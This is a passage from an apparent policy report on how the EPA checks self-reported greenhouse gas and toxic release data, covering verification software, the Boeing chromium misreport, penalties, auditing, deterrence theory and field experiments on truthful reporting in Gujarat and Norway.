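6. After the company submits the report, EPA can read the summary, which shows the results of the checks without the inputs themselves.

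Companies can override the tool's calculation by ticking a box marked "Enter/Report Alternate Result" and typing in their own figure. This is reasonable because the company may know about something unusual at the plant that the tool doesn't allow for. In the design Grogan-McCulloch describes, the tool records the override and any difference between the two figures, which prompts EPA to look more closely after submission. If the engineer replaced 54,440 tonnes with 45,440, EPA would learn of the override and that the figures didn't match.

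But the engineer could get almost the same answer without an override by entering 835 million cubic feet of gas instead of a billion. The tool would calculate about 45,460 tonnes, with no discrepancy to flag. The tool ensures that the emissions follow from the inputs, but it can't establish that the inputs are true.

EPA therefore made companies that use the tool keep their records, including the file of inputs, for five years instead of three. All the files have the same format, so an inspector can quickly repeat the calculations and compare several years. EPA also added about 20 items to the annual report to help with verification (EPA 2015). An inspector would still need to see the gas bills, because the file contains only what the engineer typed.

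EPA can set an expected range for an input in advance, but the secrecy also prevents it from comparing the actual inputs from every plant in an industry to find outliers. EPA can't run a new check on old inputs either, because it never had them.

EPA considered two other designs. The first would have stored the inputs on EPA's computers in encrypted form, with only the company holding the key. Several employees could have worked on the same report without passing files to each other, and they could have paused and resumed work without saving anything locally. But EPA expected some companies to be uneasy about leaving the data with the agency, even in encrypted form. If a company had lost its key, EPA couldn't have recovered the inputs, and someone would have had to enter them again. A company with many plants would have had to manage many keys.

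Encrypted storage might have had a bigger advantage than convenience, because EPA would have held a fixed copy of each company's inputs that an inspector could have asked the company to unlock. Under the chosen design, the company has the only copy and could in principle alter several inputs later, as long as they still produced the emissions it had reported.

The second alternative was a program that companies would have installed on their own computers and that would have sent EPA only the summary. This would have given companies the most control over their secrets, but the program couldn't easily have compared the inputs with the rest of the annual report, which would still have been in e-GGRT. EPA would also have had to maintain versions for different operating systems, persuade thousands of companies to install each update, and find a way to confirm that they were using the right version.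 Many engineers would have needed their IT department's permission to install the program.

### Lighter checks in the Toxics Release Inventory

EPA also uses software to warn companies about likely errors in their TRI reports before they file, and to look for more errors afterwards. EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, as archived in January 2017, lists some of the later checks. EPA looks for large changes in releases of certain chemicals of concern, and for facilities that gave significantly different data to other EPA programs. It looks for facilities that entered the same quantities for more than two years, which suggests that somebody copied the old form. It also looks for plants that have large amounts of volatile chemicals on site but report very small releases to the air, which is suspicious because volatile chemicals evaporate easily.

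These are sensible checks, but EPA can't use them to recalculate the release, because the company keeps the calculation in its own files. Grogan-McCulloch considered using TRI's approach for greenhouse gases and concluded that it would make EPA significantly less able to verify emissions.

EPA's follow-up is also weaker for TRI than for the GHGRP. GHGRP facilities have to fix a potential error or show EPA that it isn't substantive. When EPA questions a TRI report, the facility largely decides whether there was an error and, if so, sends a correction. EPA contacts hundreds of TRI facilities by phone and email, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organization. That is probably fewer than one in 20 of those that report, compared with more than two in five for the GHGRP in 2011.

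### Boeing's false chromium figures

ProPublica saw how this can go wrong when it used TRI data to map cancer risks from industrial air pollution. One of the worst places on its early map was a neighborhood of Portland, Oregon, near a Boeing aircraft parts factory with elementary schools downwind. The factory had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017, and the figure stayed near that level for the next two years. TRI combines different forms of chromium, but EPA assumed that about a fifth of the factory's releases were hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer.

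The reporters interviewed 39 people, including workers at the factory, and none of them had heard about a spike in emissions. An older EPA survey had found that chrome plating shops released an average of about a pound of chromium a year. Boeing had told Oregon's environmental regulator that the factory released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016. EPA's records implied nearly 1,167 pounds for the following year, about 2,200 times as much.

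The state's figure was right. Oregon requires companies to submit their calculations, and its officials gave ProPublica the calculations and stack tests behind Boeing's lower numbers. Five air quality scientists confirmed them. In 2016 Boeing had started counting all the chromium-containing materials it bought for the factory, without subtracting the chromium that ended up on its planes or in its pollution controls. After ProPublica asked about the figures, Boeing acknowledged the mistake and said it would amend its reports.

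EPA's screening had picked up something odd, but the follow-up failed. TRI staff asked the factory whether certain figures were accurate, the factory said they were, and EPA apparently left it there. If EPA had asked for the calculation, as Oregon did, an engineer would probably have seen that the factory had subtracted nothing for the chromium on the planes.

ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to create the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29 percent, or about 32, said they had found errors in their reports. Many of the errors were simple. Some companies had entered a number in the wrong place, and others, like Boeing, had confused the amount of a chemical they bought with the amount they released.

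The 29 percent figure can't be applied to all TRI reports, because ProPublica chose the facilities that appeared most dangerous, and a plant that accidentally adds a zero to its reported releases is more likely to make that list. Companies also had reason to correct figures that made them look bad, and ProPublica acknowledges that some may have lowered their estimates to avoid bad publicity.

The Boeing case shows that companies sometimes overstate their pollution, even when doing so hurts them. There is also evidence that companies understate it. Environmental groups estimated in 2004 that national releases of certain carcinogens were four to five times higher than companies had reported to TRI, according to ProPublica. Several facilities revised their reports for ethylene oxide, a potent carcinogen, after EPA decided that its cancer risk was 30 times higher than previously thought. Those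 revisions may have been correct, but their timing gives reason to question them.

Publication helped expose Boeing's mistake, but only after the company had repeated it for four years. Anyone could have looked up the numbers on EPA's website during that time. The discovery depended on the error being large and alarming. If Boeing had reported a tenth of its true releases, the factory would have looked clean on the map, and the reporters would have had no reason to call.

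### False reports that look normal

Suppose the gas plant's manager wants to report slightly lower emissions than the plant produced. The plant burned a billion cubic feet of gas this year and reported 980 million last year. The manager enters 960 million for this year and adjusts the related figures to match. From these entries, the inputs verification tool correctly calculates about 52,260 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is 2,180 tonnes less than the plant emitted.

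The reported amount of gas is within the expected range, and the figures in the report agree with each other. The amount is also similar to what similar plants emit, and a drop of 2 percent since last year is not unusual. The check against outside data could catch the false figure only if the plant had given another agency the true one. The representative signs the report, perhaps without knowing that anything is wrong, and EPA publishes it in the fall.

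More checks of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they would all compare the manager's numbers with other plausible numbers. Researchers can look for patterns of invented figures across thousands of reports, for instance by testing whether the leading digits follow Benford's law, but this can't detect a single carefully invented figure.

Continuous monitors have a similar problem, since software can screen the readings without showing that the instrument works properly. The full title of a 2019 report by EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems*, adds that the agency "could enhance verification of system performance". For the gas plant, the best evidence would be the supplier's invoices, which EPA would have to request or send an inspector to see.

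## Inspections, audits and penalties in practice

EPA has the legal power to demand a gas plant's fuel invoices, but it visits few of the companies that report, and when it fines a company, it is usually for failing to file a report. EPA can often prove that a report is missing by comparing its own database with the company's sales or import records, but to prove that a reported figure is wrong, it usually needs evidence from inside the plant.

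### The power to inspect

Section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which EPA used to create the GHGRP, also lets EPA inspectors enter a plant, copy records, examine monitoring equipment and take their own emissions samples. EPA can demand records by letter too. For such inspections, the GHGRP rule requires companies to keep a list of their emitting equipment, the data behind each calculation, calibration test results, and a written plan that explains how they collect the data and who is responsible.

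EPA's inspection authority is weaker for TRI. A facility must keep the records behind its form on site, but the 1986 act gave EPA no explicit right to inspect them. EPA had to rely on inspection powers in other environmental laws, according to *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program* (Peach, 1991), Senate testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO asked Congress to give EPA explicit authority to inspect under TRI.

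EPA generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, but most reporters in both programs have to keep their records for only three. A company can therefore lawfully throw away the evidence while EPA can still fine it. Companies that use the inputs verification tool must keep their records for five years, which closes this gap.

### Maximum penalties, prosecution and citizen suits

A court can fine a company up to $124,426 a day for each violation of the Clean Air Act, and breaking the GHGRP rule counts as a violation. EPA can also impose fines of up to $59,114 a day without going to court, but the total normally can't exceed $472,901. For TRI, the maximum is $71,545 per violation, and each day a violation continues can count as another violation.

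These limits, from eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*, took effect in January 2025. Agencies normally raise them for inflation every January. But the 2025 government shutdown prevented collection of the October price data they needed, so the White House budget office (OMB) told them in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 amounts.

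If a court imposed the maximum penalty, a company that filed its greenhouse gas report a year late would owe about $45 million. In the published cases, no one has paid close to that for a GHGRP violation.

Someone who lies on purpose can also go to prison. The Clean Air Act sets a maximum of two years for a first offense of knowingly making a false material statement in a required report or tampering with a required monitor. The right-to-know act has no criminal penalty for false TRI reports, so prosecutors would have to use the general federal law against lying to the government, which carries up to five years. EPA interprets this law as also covering a company that knowingly fails to file. In all these cases, the prosecutor must prove that the person acted knowingly, so the representative who signed the gas plant's report without knowing about the false fuel figure would have committed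 no crime.

Members of the public can sue a facility that fails to complete and submit a TRI form, after giving 60 days' notice. The Supreme Court made these suits much less useful in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago steel company had filed no forms for years, then filed them all when an environmental group sent its notice. The Court threw out the group's suit because any fine would go to the Treasury and wouldn't repair any harm the late reports had done to the group. A company can therefore usually escape a citizen suit by filing as soon as it gets the notice, though EPA can still fine it. It is also doubtful that members of the public can use their right to sue over missing forms against a company that submitted a form with a wrong number.

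Citizen suits probably can't be used to enforce the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP). The Clean Air Act allows them mainly over emission standards and limitations, and the GHGRP only requires reports.

### The argument over third-party verification

Some greenhouse gas programs make companies hire an outside firm to check their reports. California requires this of its large emitters, and the European Union requires it of the plants in its carbon market. EPA considered the same requirement for the GHGRP and rejected it in 2009. The idea was raised again when EPA asked for ways to verify emissions without collecting sensitive inputs, and EPA rejected it again in 2013.

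The case for outside verifiers is that they can check records EPA's software can't access. A verifier at the gas plant could compare the reported fuel with the gas bills without the sensitive figures leaving the site. The company would pay, so the number of plants checked wouldn't depend on EPA's budget.

One of EPA's objections in the memo by Grogan-McCulloch is the cost, which EPA had estimated at thousands of dollars per facility. If the average fee were $5,000, the more than 8,000 reporters would together pay over $40 million a year, about four times what EPA spends on the whole program. But the fee would add only about 14 percent to the $37,000 that EPA now says the average reporter spends.

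Conflict of interest is a more serious objection. A verifier that wants the same client next year has a reason to overlook problems, and field experiments on auditors have shown that this incentive can badly distort their reports. EPA would have had to write standards for verifiers, accredit them, and check for conflicts of interest every time a company hired one. Grogan-McCulloch expected the system to take several years to build.

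Verification would also have delayed publication. It took three to six months in existing programs, and EPA would then have needed about four months for its own checks. Doing both at once might have confused companies with two sets of questions. Publication would have come eight to ten months after the March deadline. EPA usually takes seven or eight months anyway, so the extra delay might have been modest, unless the causes of EPA's current delays had added more time.

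EPA also wanted to keep all the data in one place, where it could spot trends and outliers. A verifier who sees only three cement plants can't tell whether one of them looks unusual compared with the other ninety. This is a good reason for EPA to keep its own checks, but it could have required verifiers as well. EPA's estimate of the delay assumes that it would do both.

EPA therefore kept self-certification followed by its own review. EPA's *How are emissions data verified?* (2018) describes this as electronic review combined with "a flexible and adaptive program of on-site auditing". The review software clearly exists, but it is harder to tell how much auditing EPA has done, because it doesn't seem to publish a count of its GHGRP site visits.

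Some commenters suggested relying on inspections alone. Grogan-McCulloch answered that even 100 visits a year would reach only 1.25 percent of reporters, so a typical plant would be inspected once in 80 years. Visits that rare can't be the main way to correct reports, but 100 visits to randomly chosen plants would be enough to learn roughly how accurate the reports are. If inspectors found material errors at 20 of the 100, EPA could be fairly confident that the rate among all reporters was between 13 and 29 percent. That would settle the question left open by the follow-up counts for 2010 and 2011.

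### What site visits find that software misses

The 2019 report by the EPA Office of Inspector General offers a rare comparison of electronic checks with site visits. It covers power plants that must hold an allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides they emit. Because allowances are worth money, a plant would gain by underreporting its emissions. Most of the plants measure their emissions with continuous monitors.

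The auditors picked 77 generating units at random and recalculated the results of about 234,000 quality tests on the units' monitors. In every case, the plant's data supported the pass or fail it had reported. The auditors found only minor discrepancies. In 2.4 percent of the tests, the plant had passed but had recorded the wrong one of two permitted standards. In eight of the daily tests, the recalculated error differed from the reported one because the plant had later changed its monitoring plan.

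This is a very good result for the software, but it rests entirely on the plants' own numbers.

EPA relies on field audits to check the monitors themselves. An auditor inspects the equipment, watches a calibration test, reads the maintenance log and talks to the staff. From January 2016 through June 2018, EPA and its contractor audited 16 of more than 1,000 facilities. Nearly all of their 50 recommendations concerned conditions that only a visit would have revealed. Most were about updating monitoring and quality plans, recording events in the log, or using the correct procedure to replace missing data.

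The Inspector General didn't estimate how many tons of emissions these problems had hidden or added, though it may be very few. EPA had also picked large plants with high emissions, so the 16 plants don't represent the rest. But the audits show that a plant can pass thousands of automated checks while its monitoring program has several faults.

Plants test their monitors with cylinders of gas of a known concentration. In 2009 the same office had found that EPA had no reasonable assurance that the cylinders contained what their labels claimed. If a cylinder labeled 100 parts per million really held 105, a monitor adjusted to match the label would read about 5 percent low but still pass its daily test, and an auditor watching the test would see nothing wrong. EPA responded with a program to test the gases.

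EPA spent about $60,000 a year on six to eight field audits, or $7,500 to $10,000 each. At $10,000 a visit, 100 GHGRP inspections would cost $1 million a year, a tenth of what EPA spends on that program. A refinery would take longer to inspect than a power plant's monitors, so the true cost might be several times higher, but it would still be much less than the cost of third-party verification for every reporter.

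EPA expected the states to do many of the audits. State agencies once committed in their grant agreements to audit 10 percent of the facilities in their area, but that commitment disappeared sometime between 2004 and 2010. Of the ten states the Inspector General contacted, only Michigan said it did these audits, and it hadn't done any recently. New Hampshire did equivalent checks every year at all six of its plants.

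### Facilities that never filed

In TRI's early years, the biggest known failure was that many facilities didn't report at all. Using data from 39 states, Peach estimated that at least 36 percent of the facilities that should have reported for 1988 hadn't. That meant at least 10,000 facilities were missing, compared with just over 19,000 that filed. Officials in some states put the nonreporting rate in their own state well above half.

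EPA found very few of the facilities that failed to file required reports. By March 1990, its regional offices had identified 403 non-filers, issued 209 civil complaints, and resolved 68. If 10,000 facilities had failed to file, EPA had identified about 4 percent of them and resolved cases against less than 1 percent. GAO found that several regional offices weren't using adequate methods to look for non-filers.

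EPA did even less to check the reports it received. Its regional offices had reviewed data quality at 27 facilities, or about one in 700 of those that filed. The reviews found missing forms for some chemicals, as well as reported releases that were too high or too low. EPA officials told GAO that they didn't expect to do many more reviews, and GAO thought it understandable that EPA used its few inspectors to look for non-filers first.

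In *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, Brehm and Hamilton (1996) used 1991 data on Minnesota facilities to study whether non-filers were more often hiding large releases or unaware of TRI. EPA needs more inspectors and bigger fines if non-filers are hiding releases, but a letter might be enough if they have never heard of the program.

A regulator's records show only the violators it caught. If Minnesota had caught 40 non-filers among 1,000 covered facilities, those might have been all of them, or a tenth of 400. The model therefore estimates together whether the law covers a facility, whether a covered facility breaks it, and whether the regulator detects the violation. To separate the three, it uses facts about each facility that should affect one more than the others.

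Brehm and Hamilton found that signs of ignorance of the rules explained non-filing better than signs of evasion did. The violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts. This finding depends on choosing the right signs of ignorance, since a small firm might also not file because it expects nobody to check. The study also covers only one state in one early year. But if the same was true elsewhere, the 36 percent of facilities missing from TRI accounted for much less than 36 percent of the pollution.

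### Penalties for missing and wrong reports

EPA's *Enforcement Response Policy for Section 313* (1992), which sets out how staff should calculate TRI fines, allows no reduction for companies that did not know the law. The fine depends on the type of violation, how much of the chemical the facility handles, and the size of the company. EPA calculates it separately for each chemical, facility and year.

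These are the amounts in the 2017 update for a company with at least 50 employees and $10 million in sales, at a facility that handles ten times the reporting threshold or more:

| TRI violation | Starting fine |
|---|---|
| Report missing for a year or more | $40,779 |
| No supporting records | $32,623 |
| Wrong data that EPA discovers | $24,467 |
| Report less than a year late | $16,312, plus about $67 a day |
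| Wrong data that the company discloses after November 30 of the year the report was due | $8,156 |
| Wrong data that the company discloses by that date | $3,262 |

The fine for reporting a wrong figure is 60 percent of the fine for not reporting at all. At the daily rate for late reports, a report filed about four months late draws the same fine as one with a wrong figure. For a small company that handles less of the chemical, the fine for a wrong figure starts at $2,447.

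This ranking makes sense if the main purpose of TRI is to give the public some information about every plant. Neighbors learn nothing when a report is missing, while an inaccurate report may still be roughly right. But a report that understates a plant's releases by 90 percent could be worse than none, because it would reassure people who should be worried. The heavy fine for having no records is easier to defend. Without it, a company with a bad figure could save money by destroying the calculation behind it.

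TRI accepts any reasonable estimate, so to penalize a wrong figure EPA also has to show that the facility ignored readily available data or used them unreasonably. EPA generally takes no action if a company revises a figure because it has obtained new information or a better method.

Most of the TRI cases that turn up in settlements and rulings are small and involve missing or late reports. EPA sought $21,100 from an Arizona container company over a single styrene form (*Order Denying Respondent's Motion for Accelerated Decision*, 2008). A judge fined Steeltech $61,736 for nine reporting violations, in a case that reached EPA's Environmental Appeals Board (*In re Steeltech, Limited*, 1999). Lion's *EPA Enforcement Roundup*, a trade newsletter, lists a New York manufacturer that paid $45,400 for not reporting nitrate compounds for two years and a New Jersey chemical plant that paid $39,800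 for three years of missing reports. Lion also reports that a Connecticut waste treatment plant paid $30,688 for six overdue reports, or about $5,100 each.

EPA has fined companies for reporting wrong figures. In 2001 Catalytica Bay View, a California maker of drugs and pesticides, paid $71,673 to settle nine counts of failing to file complete and accurate forms, one late form and eight counts of incomplete records. EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results* describes this as one of the first times that Region 9, the agency's office for California and nearby states, had taken action over data quality errors, and companies there had by then been filing for 13 years. Lion also lists a metal finisher in Puerto Rico that paid $22,900 for inaccurate figures on two chemicals and late reports on another.

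The published GHGRP cases involve companies that import hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Importing less than 20 tonnes of HFC-134a, a common HFC, is enough to require a report. Imports are also a good place to look for missing reports because each legal shipment leaves a customs record.

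In March 2023, EPA (2023) announced what it called landmark settlements with three importers that had failed to report their imports. Artsen Chemical America paid $247,601, Harp USA paid $275,000, and the IGas companies paid $382,473. The largest fine is about the maximum a court could now impose for three days of violations. By October 2024, EPA's *Enforcement of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* listed six settlements with HFC importers and 14 notices of violation, half of them to companies in the IGas group. In January 2025, EPA (2025) approved a pilot program of expedited settlements for importers for some GHGRP violations, which should let its staff handle simple cases faster.

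EPA doesn't seem to publish a count of fines for wrong figures under either program, so the exact rate is unknown. In the cases above, at least two TRI companies paid penalties partly for inaccurate data, and none of the three GHGRP fines was for understating emissions from a plant. EPA's list covers only HFC importers, so there may be other GHGRP fines. Even so, EPA apparently resolved nearly all of its thousands of queries about the 2011 greenhouse gas reports by asking for a correction or an explanation.

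Fines are scarce even though ProPublica found plenty of wrong figures in TRI reports. A likely explanation is that EPA seldom looks for evidence of errors and, when it finds one, prefers a corrected report to a legal fight.

### Discounts for companies that confess

EPA also waives many fines to encourage companies to report their own violations. Its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995 and took its present form in 2000, applies to most federal environmental laws. To qualify, a company must find the violation through a regular audit or compliance system, tell EPA within 21 days, normally fix the problem within 60 days, and take steps to prevent it from happening again. The company must not be a repeat offender, and the violation must not have caused serious harm.

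A company that reports its own violation and meets all of EPA's conditions pays no penalty for the seriousness of the violation. If it found the problem by chance instead of through a regular system, that part of the penalty is reduced by 75 percent. EPA can still charge for any money the company saved by breaking the rule, but for a late form that is often only the cost of the paperwork. EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting the company, although individuals can still face charges. Since 2015, companies have been able to report their violations online, and for many right-to-know violations the system grants the waiver automatically, subject to spot checks.

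The TRI policy has its own, smaller discounts. A company that admits to a missing report gets 25 percent off its penalty, and up to another 25 percent if it does so within 30 days of discovering the problem and takes steps to comply in future. For wrong data, the table already includes the discount, which is 87 percent for a company that corrects its figure by November 30.

Under both policies, a company that waits to disclose a violation until EPA has scheduled an inspection can't claim the penalty discount. The Audit Policy also excludes violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires, so a power plant can't claim the discount for a violation detected by its mandatory stack monitor.

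These discounts are most useful for the honest mistakes and forgotten forms that seem to make up much of TRI's misreporting. Boeing could have used them if its staff had noticed the chromium error before ProPublica called. But the manager who invented the gas plant's fuel figure would confess only if EPA seemed likely to find out.

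## Theory and field experiments on truthful reporting

Economists usually treat a false report as a gamble. The company gains if the lie succeeds and pays a penalty if the regulator finds out. If it cares only about money, it tells the truth when

p × F ≥ g

If a false report brings a gain of g and has a chance p of being detected, the penalty F must be at least g divided by p to deter it. A regulator that rarely catches lies therefore has to set a large penalty for those it does catch.

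### How large a penalty rare visits require

The 100 visits a year that Grogan-McCulloch imagined would reach 1.25 percent of GHGRP reporters. Suppose EPA chose the plants at random, caught every false report at the plants it visited, and had no other way to catch one. Then p would be 0.0125, and the penalty would have to be at least 80 times the gain from lying to deter it. If the gas plant's false fuel figure were worth $10,000 to the company, the penalty would have to be at least $800,000, which is more than EPA can normally impose without going to court.

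Inspectors also miss things. To get the overall chance of detection, multiply the chance of a visit by the chance that the visit exposes the lie:

| Chance that a visit exposes the lie | Overall chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25% | 80 |
| 50% | 0.625% | 160 |
| 25% | 0.3125% | 320 |
| 10% | 0.125% | 800 |

An inspector can ask for fuel invoices, so a lie about fuel purchases would probably go near the top of the table, while a lie about how often a valve leaked last spring would go near the bottom.

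These figures apply if an inspector looks only at the latest report. If the inspector checks every year for which the company still has records, each report has several chances of being checked. With three years of records, the chance of at least one visit is 3.7 percent, and the multiple falls from 80 to 27. With five years, it falls to 16. Keeping records longer therefore strengthens deterrence without requiring more EPA visits.

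The penalty in the formula, F, includes everything the company loses when the regulator catches it, such as legal fees and business from angry customers. But if EPA only asks for a corrected report, F may be close to zero. Then even certain detection wouldn't deter a lie, because the company would only have to report the true figures a few months late.

### Why confessing should cost less than getting caught

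Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out what a regulator gains by letting violators report themselves. In their basic model, each person decides whether to commit a harmful act that brings them a benefit b. The regulator examines each person with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a penalty s. People therefore commit the act if b is at least ps, the expected penalty.

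The regulator then offers a smaller, certain penalty r to anyone who confesses. A violator confesses if r is no more than ps. If the regulator sets r equal to ps, the same people commit the act as before, because their expected penalty is the same. But they all confess, so the regulator no longer has to examine them.

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 companies, examines 10 percent of them at a cost of $10,000 each, and fines violators $100,000. The expected penalty is $10,000, and 300 companies gain more than that by breaking the rule. Without confessions, the regulator spends $1 million on 100 examinations and catches about 30 violators, who pay $3 million in total.

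Now the regulator offers to settle for $10,000 with any company that confesses. The 300 violators accept and together pay the same $3 million. The regulator examines 10 percent of the other 700 companies, which costs $700,000. It therefore saves $300,000 without encouraging any more violations.

The discount has to be the right size. If confessing cost $15,000, nobody would do it. If it cost $5,000, every violator would confess, but breaking the rule would now be worthwhile for companies that gain between $5,000 and $10,000 from it. The regulator also has to keep examining companies that claim to be innocent, even though in the model they all are, because violators confess only out of fear of an examination.

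Companies that dislike risk have another reason to accept the offer, since they would rather pay $10,000 for certain than take a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000.

In a 1993 analysis, Arun Malik concluded that self-reporting saves money by letting the regulator target its monitoring, according to the later study *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with Self-Reporting Requirement*.

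That saving can disappear if penalties are expensive to collect, a cost that Kaplow and Shavell set at zero. In the example, the regulator collects 30 penalties without confessions and 300 with them. If collecting each penalty took $2,000 of staff time, the extra 270 would cost $540,000, more than the regulator saves on examinations. Self-reporting therefore lowers enforcement costs most clearly when examinations are expensive and penalties are easy to process, as with an automatic online settlement.

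EPA's discounts look badly matched to deliberate violations. A company that corrects a wrong TRI figure early enough saves 87 percent of the fine, so it would gain by confessing only if it thought EPA was at least 13 percent likely to find the error. For a missing report, the discount is at most about half, so the chance would have to be at least about 50 percent. In TRI's early years, EPA had identified only about 4 percent of the facilities that failed to report.

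### Where the theory doesn't fit EPA's programs

Kaplow and Shavell model self-reporting as confessing to a violation, but a plant that files an accurate GHGRP or TRI report usually isn't confessing to one, because neither program limits pollution. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, comes somewhat closer to these programs by modeling a firm that faces a pollution standard and a separate reporting requirement, both imperfectly enforced. His model fits a plant whose TRI report might reveal that it broke its air permit limits.

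For most plants, the gain from lying comes from avoiding other people's reactions to a high number. Neighbors might protest, or a customer might prefer a cleaner supplier. This gain is often small, so a small penalty or an employee's ordinary reluctance to sign a false statement may outweigh it. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect fairly honest reports from programs that inspect so few plants.

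It also means honesty could decline if more money depended on the numbers. Suppose the postponed methane charge came to $1,000 a tonne. A company that hid 500 tonnes would save $500,000, and at a 1.25 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $40 million to offset that gain. The form and the signature would be the same, but we could learn little from the old reports about how honest the new ones were.

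Kaplow and Shavell also assume that violators know what they have done. That assumption is wrong for many of TRI's missing reports, which Brehm and Hamilton traced mainly to ignorance. It is also wrong for Boeing, which overstated its chromium releases against its own interest. Such companies can't confess to a mistake they haven't noticed, though a larger fine might persuade them to check their work more carefully.

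In the basic model, the regulator examines only those who haven't reported. EPA does nearly the opposite, since its software checks the companies that file and can't examine the ones that don't. A company that has stayed out of the system may reasonably think that filing would draw more attention than staying out.

The Harrington paradox is the long-standing claim that firms obey environmental rules more than standard theory predicts. Norwegian enforcement data at first seemed to confirm it, but Nyborg and Telle (2004) argue in *A dissolving paradox* that it largely disappears on closer examination. Such questions are hard to settle with ordinary enforcement records because regulators inspect the companies they already suspect. Two experiments avoided this problem by choosing companies at random.

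### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting plants hire outside auditors, who measure air and water pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. On paper, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

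But the plants still chose and paid the auditors. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), while plants paid about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them in textiles. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

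- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

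Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants under the old rules. The auditors at these plants didn't know that anyone might check their readings.

The old system produced false readings. For particulates from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. The auditors had apparently picked numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to look odd. They also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found, presumably because writing down a typical passing number was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

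Across all pollutants, 56 percent of the colleges' readings met the legal limit. The auditors falsely reported another 29 percent as compliant. Under the new rules, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, firms were still 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules, so the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest auditors.

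The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. This fits the deterrence condition, because the regulator saved its worst penalties for extreme cases, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit.

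The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings that met the limits hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized its timing. The changes also seem to depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and re-checking alone would leave plants free to shop for a lenient auditor. Two years may also have been too short for the auditors and the colleges to start colluding.

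The reform did not get more plants to submit audits. In any given year, about three in ten plants in the sample submitted none. The results suggest that under the old rules these included some of the dirtiest plants.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested the seemingly simpler option of more inspections in Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, they raised the number of inspections at a random set of plants to the official minimum. Those plants became more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters. Inspectors probably already knew roughly where those polluters were, so the extra visits mostly went to plants with less to find.

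### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

The Norwegian experiment compared what companies admit about themselves with what an inspector finds. It took place among roughly 2,000 companies that imported goods such as toys, electronics and building products from Asia. Norway had rules about hazardous substances in these goods, but its environmental agency had done very little to enforce them before 2007. The agency knew so little about the companies that it chose at random which ones to audit. Kjetil Telle, an economist at Norway's statistics office, helped design the program.

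In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2012) analyzed 534 audits from the three rounds through 2010. In 114 audits, an official visited the company and filled in a form about its products, its waste and its knowledge of the rules. In the other 420, the company filled in the same kind of form itself and mailed it back. The agency then used each form to decide whether the company had broken a rule.

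Violations turned up in 54 percent of the visits and 30 percent of the self-audits. Because the agency had chosen the type of audit at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of real violations. The self-audits therefore detected about 44 percent fewer. (The 2012 paper mistakenly says 80 percent fewer; 54 is 80 percent more than 30.) Given the sample size, the true gap is probably between 14 and 34 percentage points.

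Not all of this gap is lying. A company that doesn't understand a rule may honestly state that it complies, and an official may notice things that the form doesn't ask about. The agency also didn't record how serious each violation was, so the companies may have admitted the worst ones and left out minor ones, or the reverse. Still, the self-audits seem to have revealed more than half of the violations that visits would have found, even though the companies were supplying evidence against themselves.

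An audit also improved later behavior. The agency found violations at 41 percent of companies it hadn't audited the year before and at 26 percent of those it had. A visit reduced violations the next year by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit by 12. Some companies may just have learned what to write on the form, although the result hardly changes when Telle adjusts for whether the later audit was a visit or a self-audit.

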